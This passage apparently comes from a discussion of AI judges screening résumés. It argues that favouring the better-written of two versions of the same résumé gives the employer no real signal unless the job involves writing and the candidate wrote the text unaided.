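When the judge is screening résumés for an employer, though, even a preference for better prose may be unwarranted. The judge is meant to find the best candidate, and two versions of one résumé describe the same person. A clearer summary gives the employer no reason to expect better work unless the job involves writing and the candidate wrote the text unaided.
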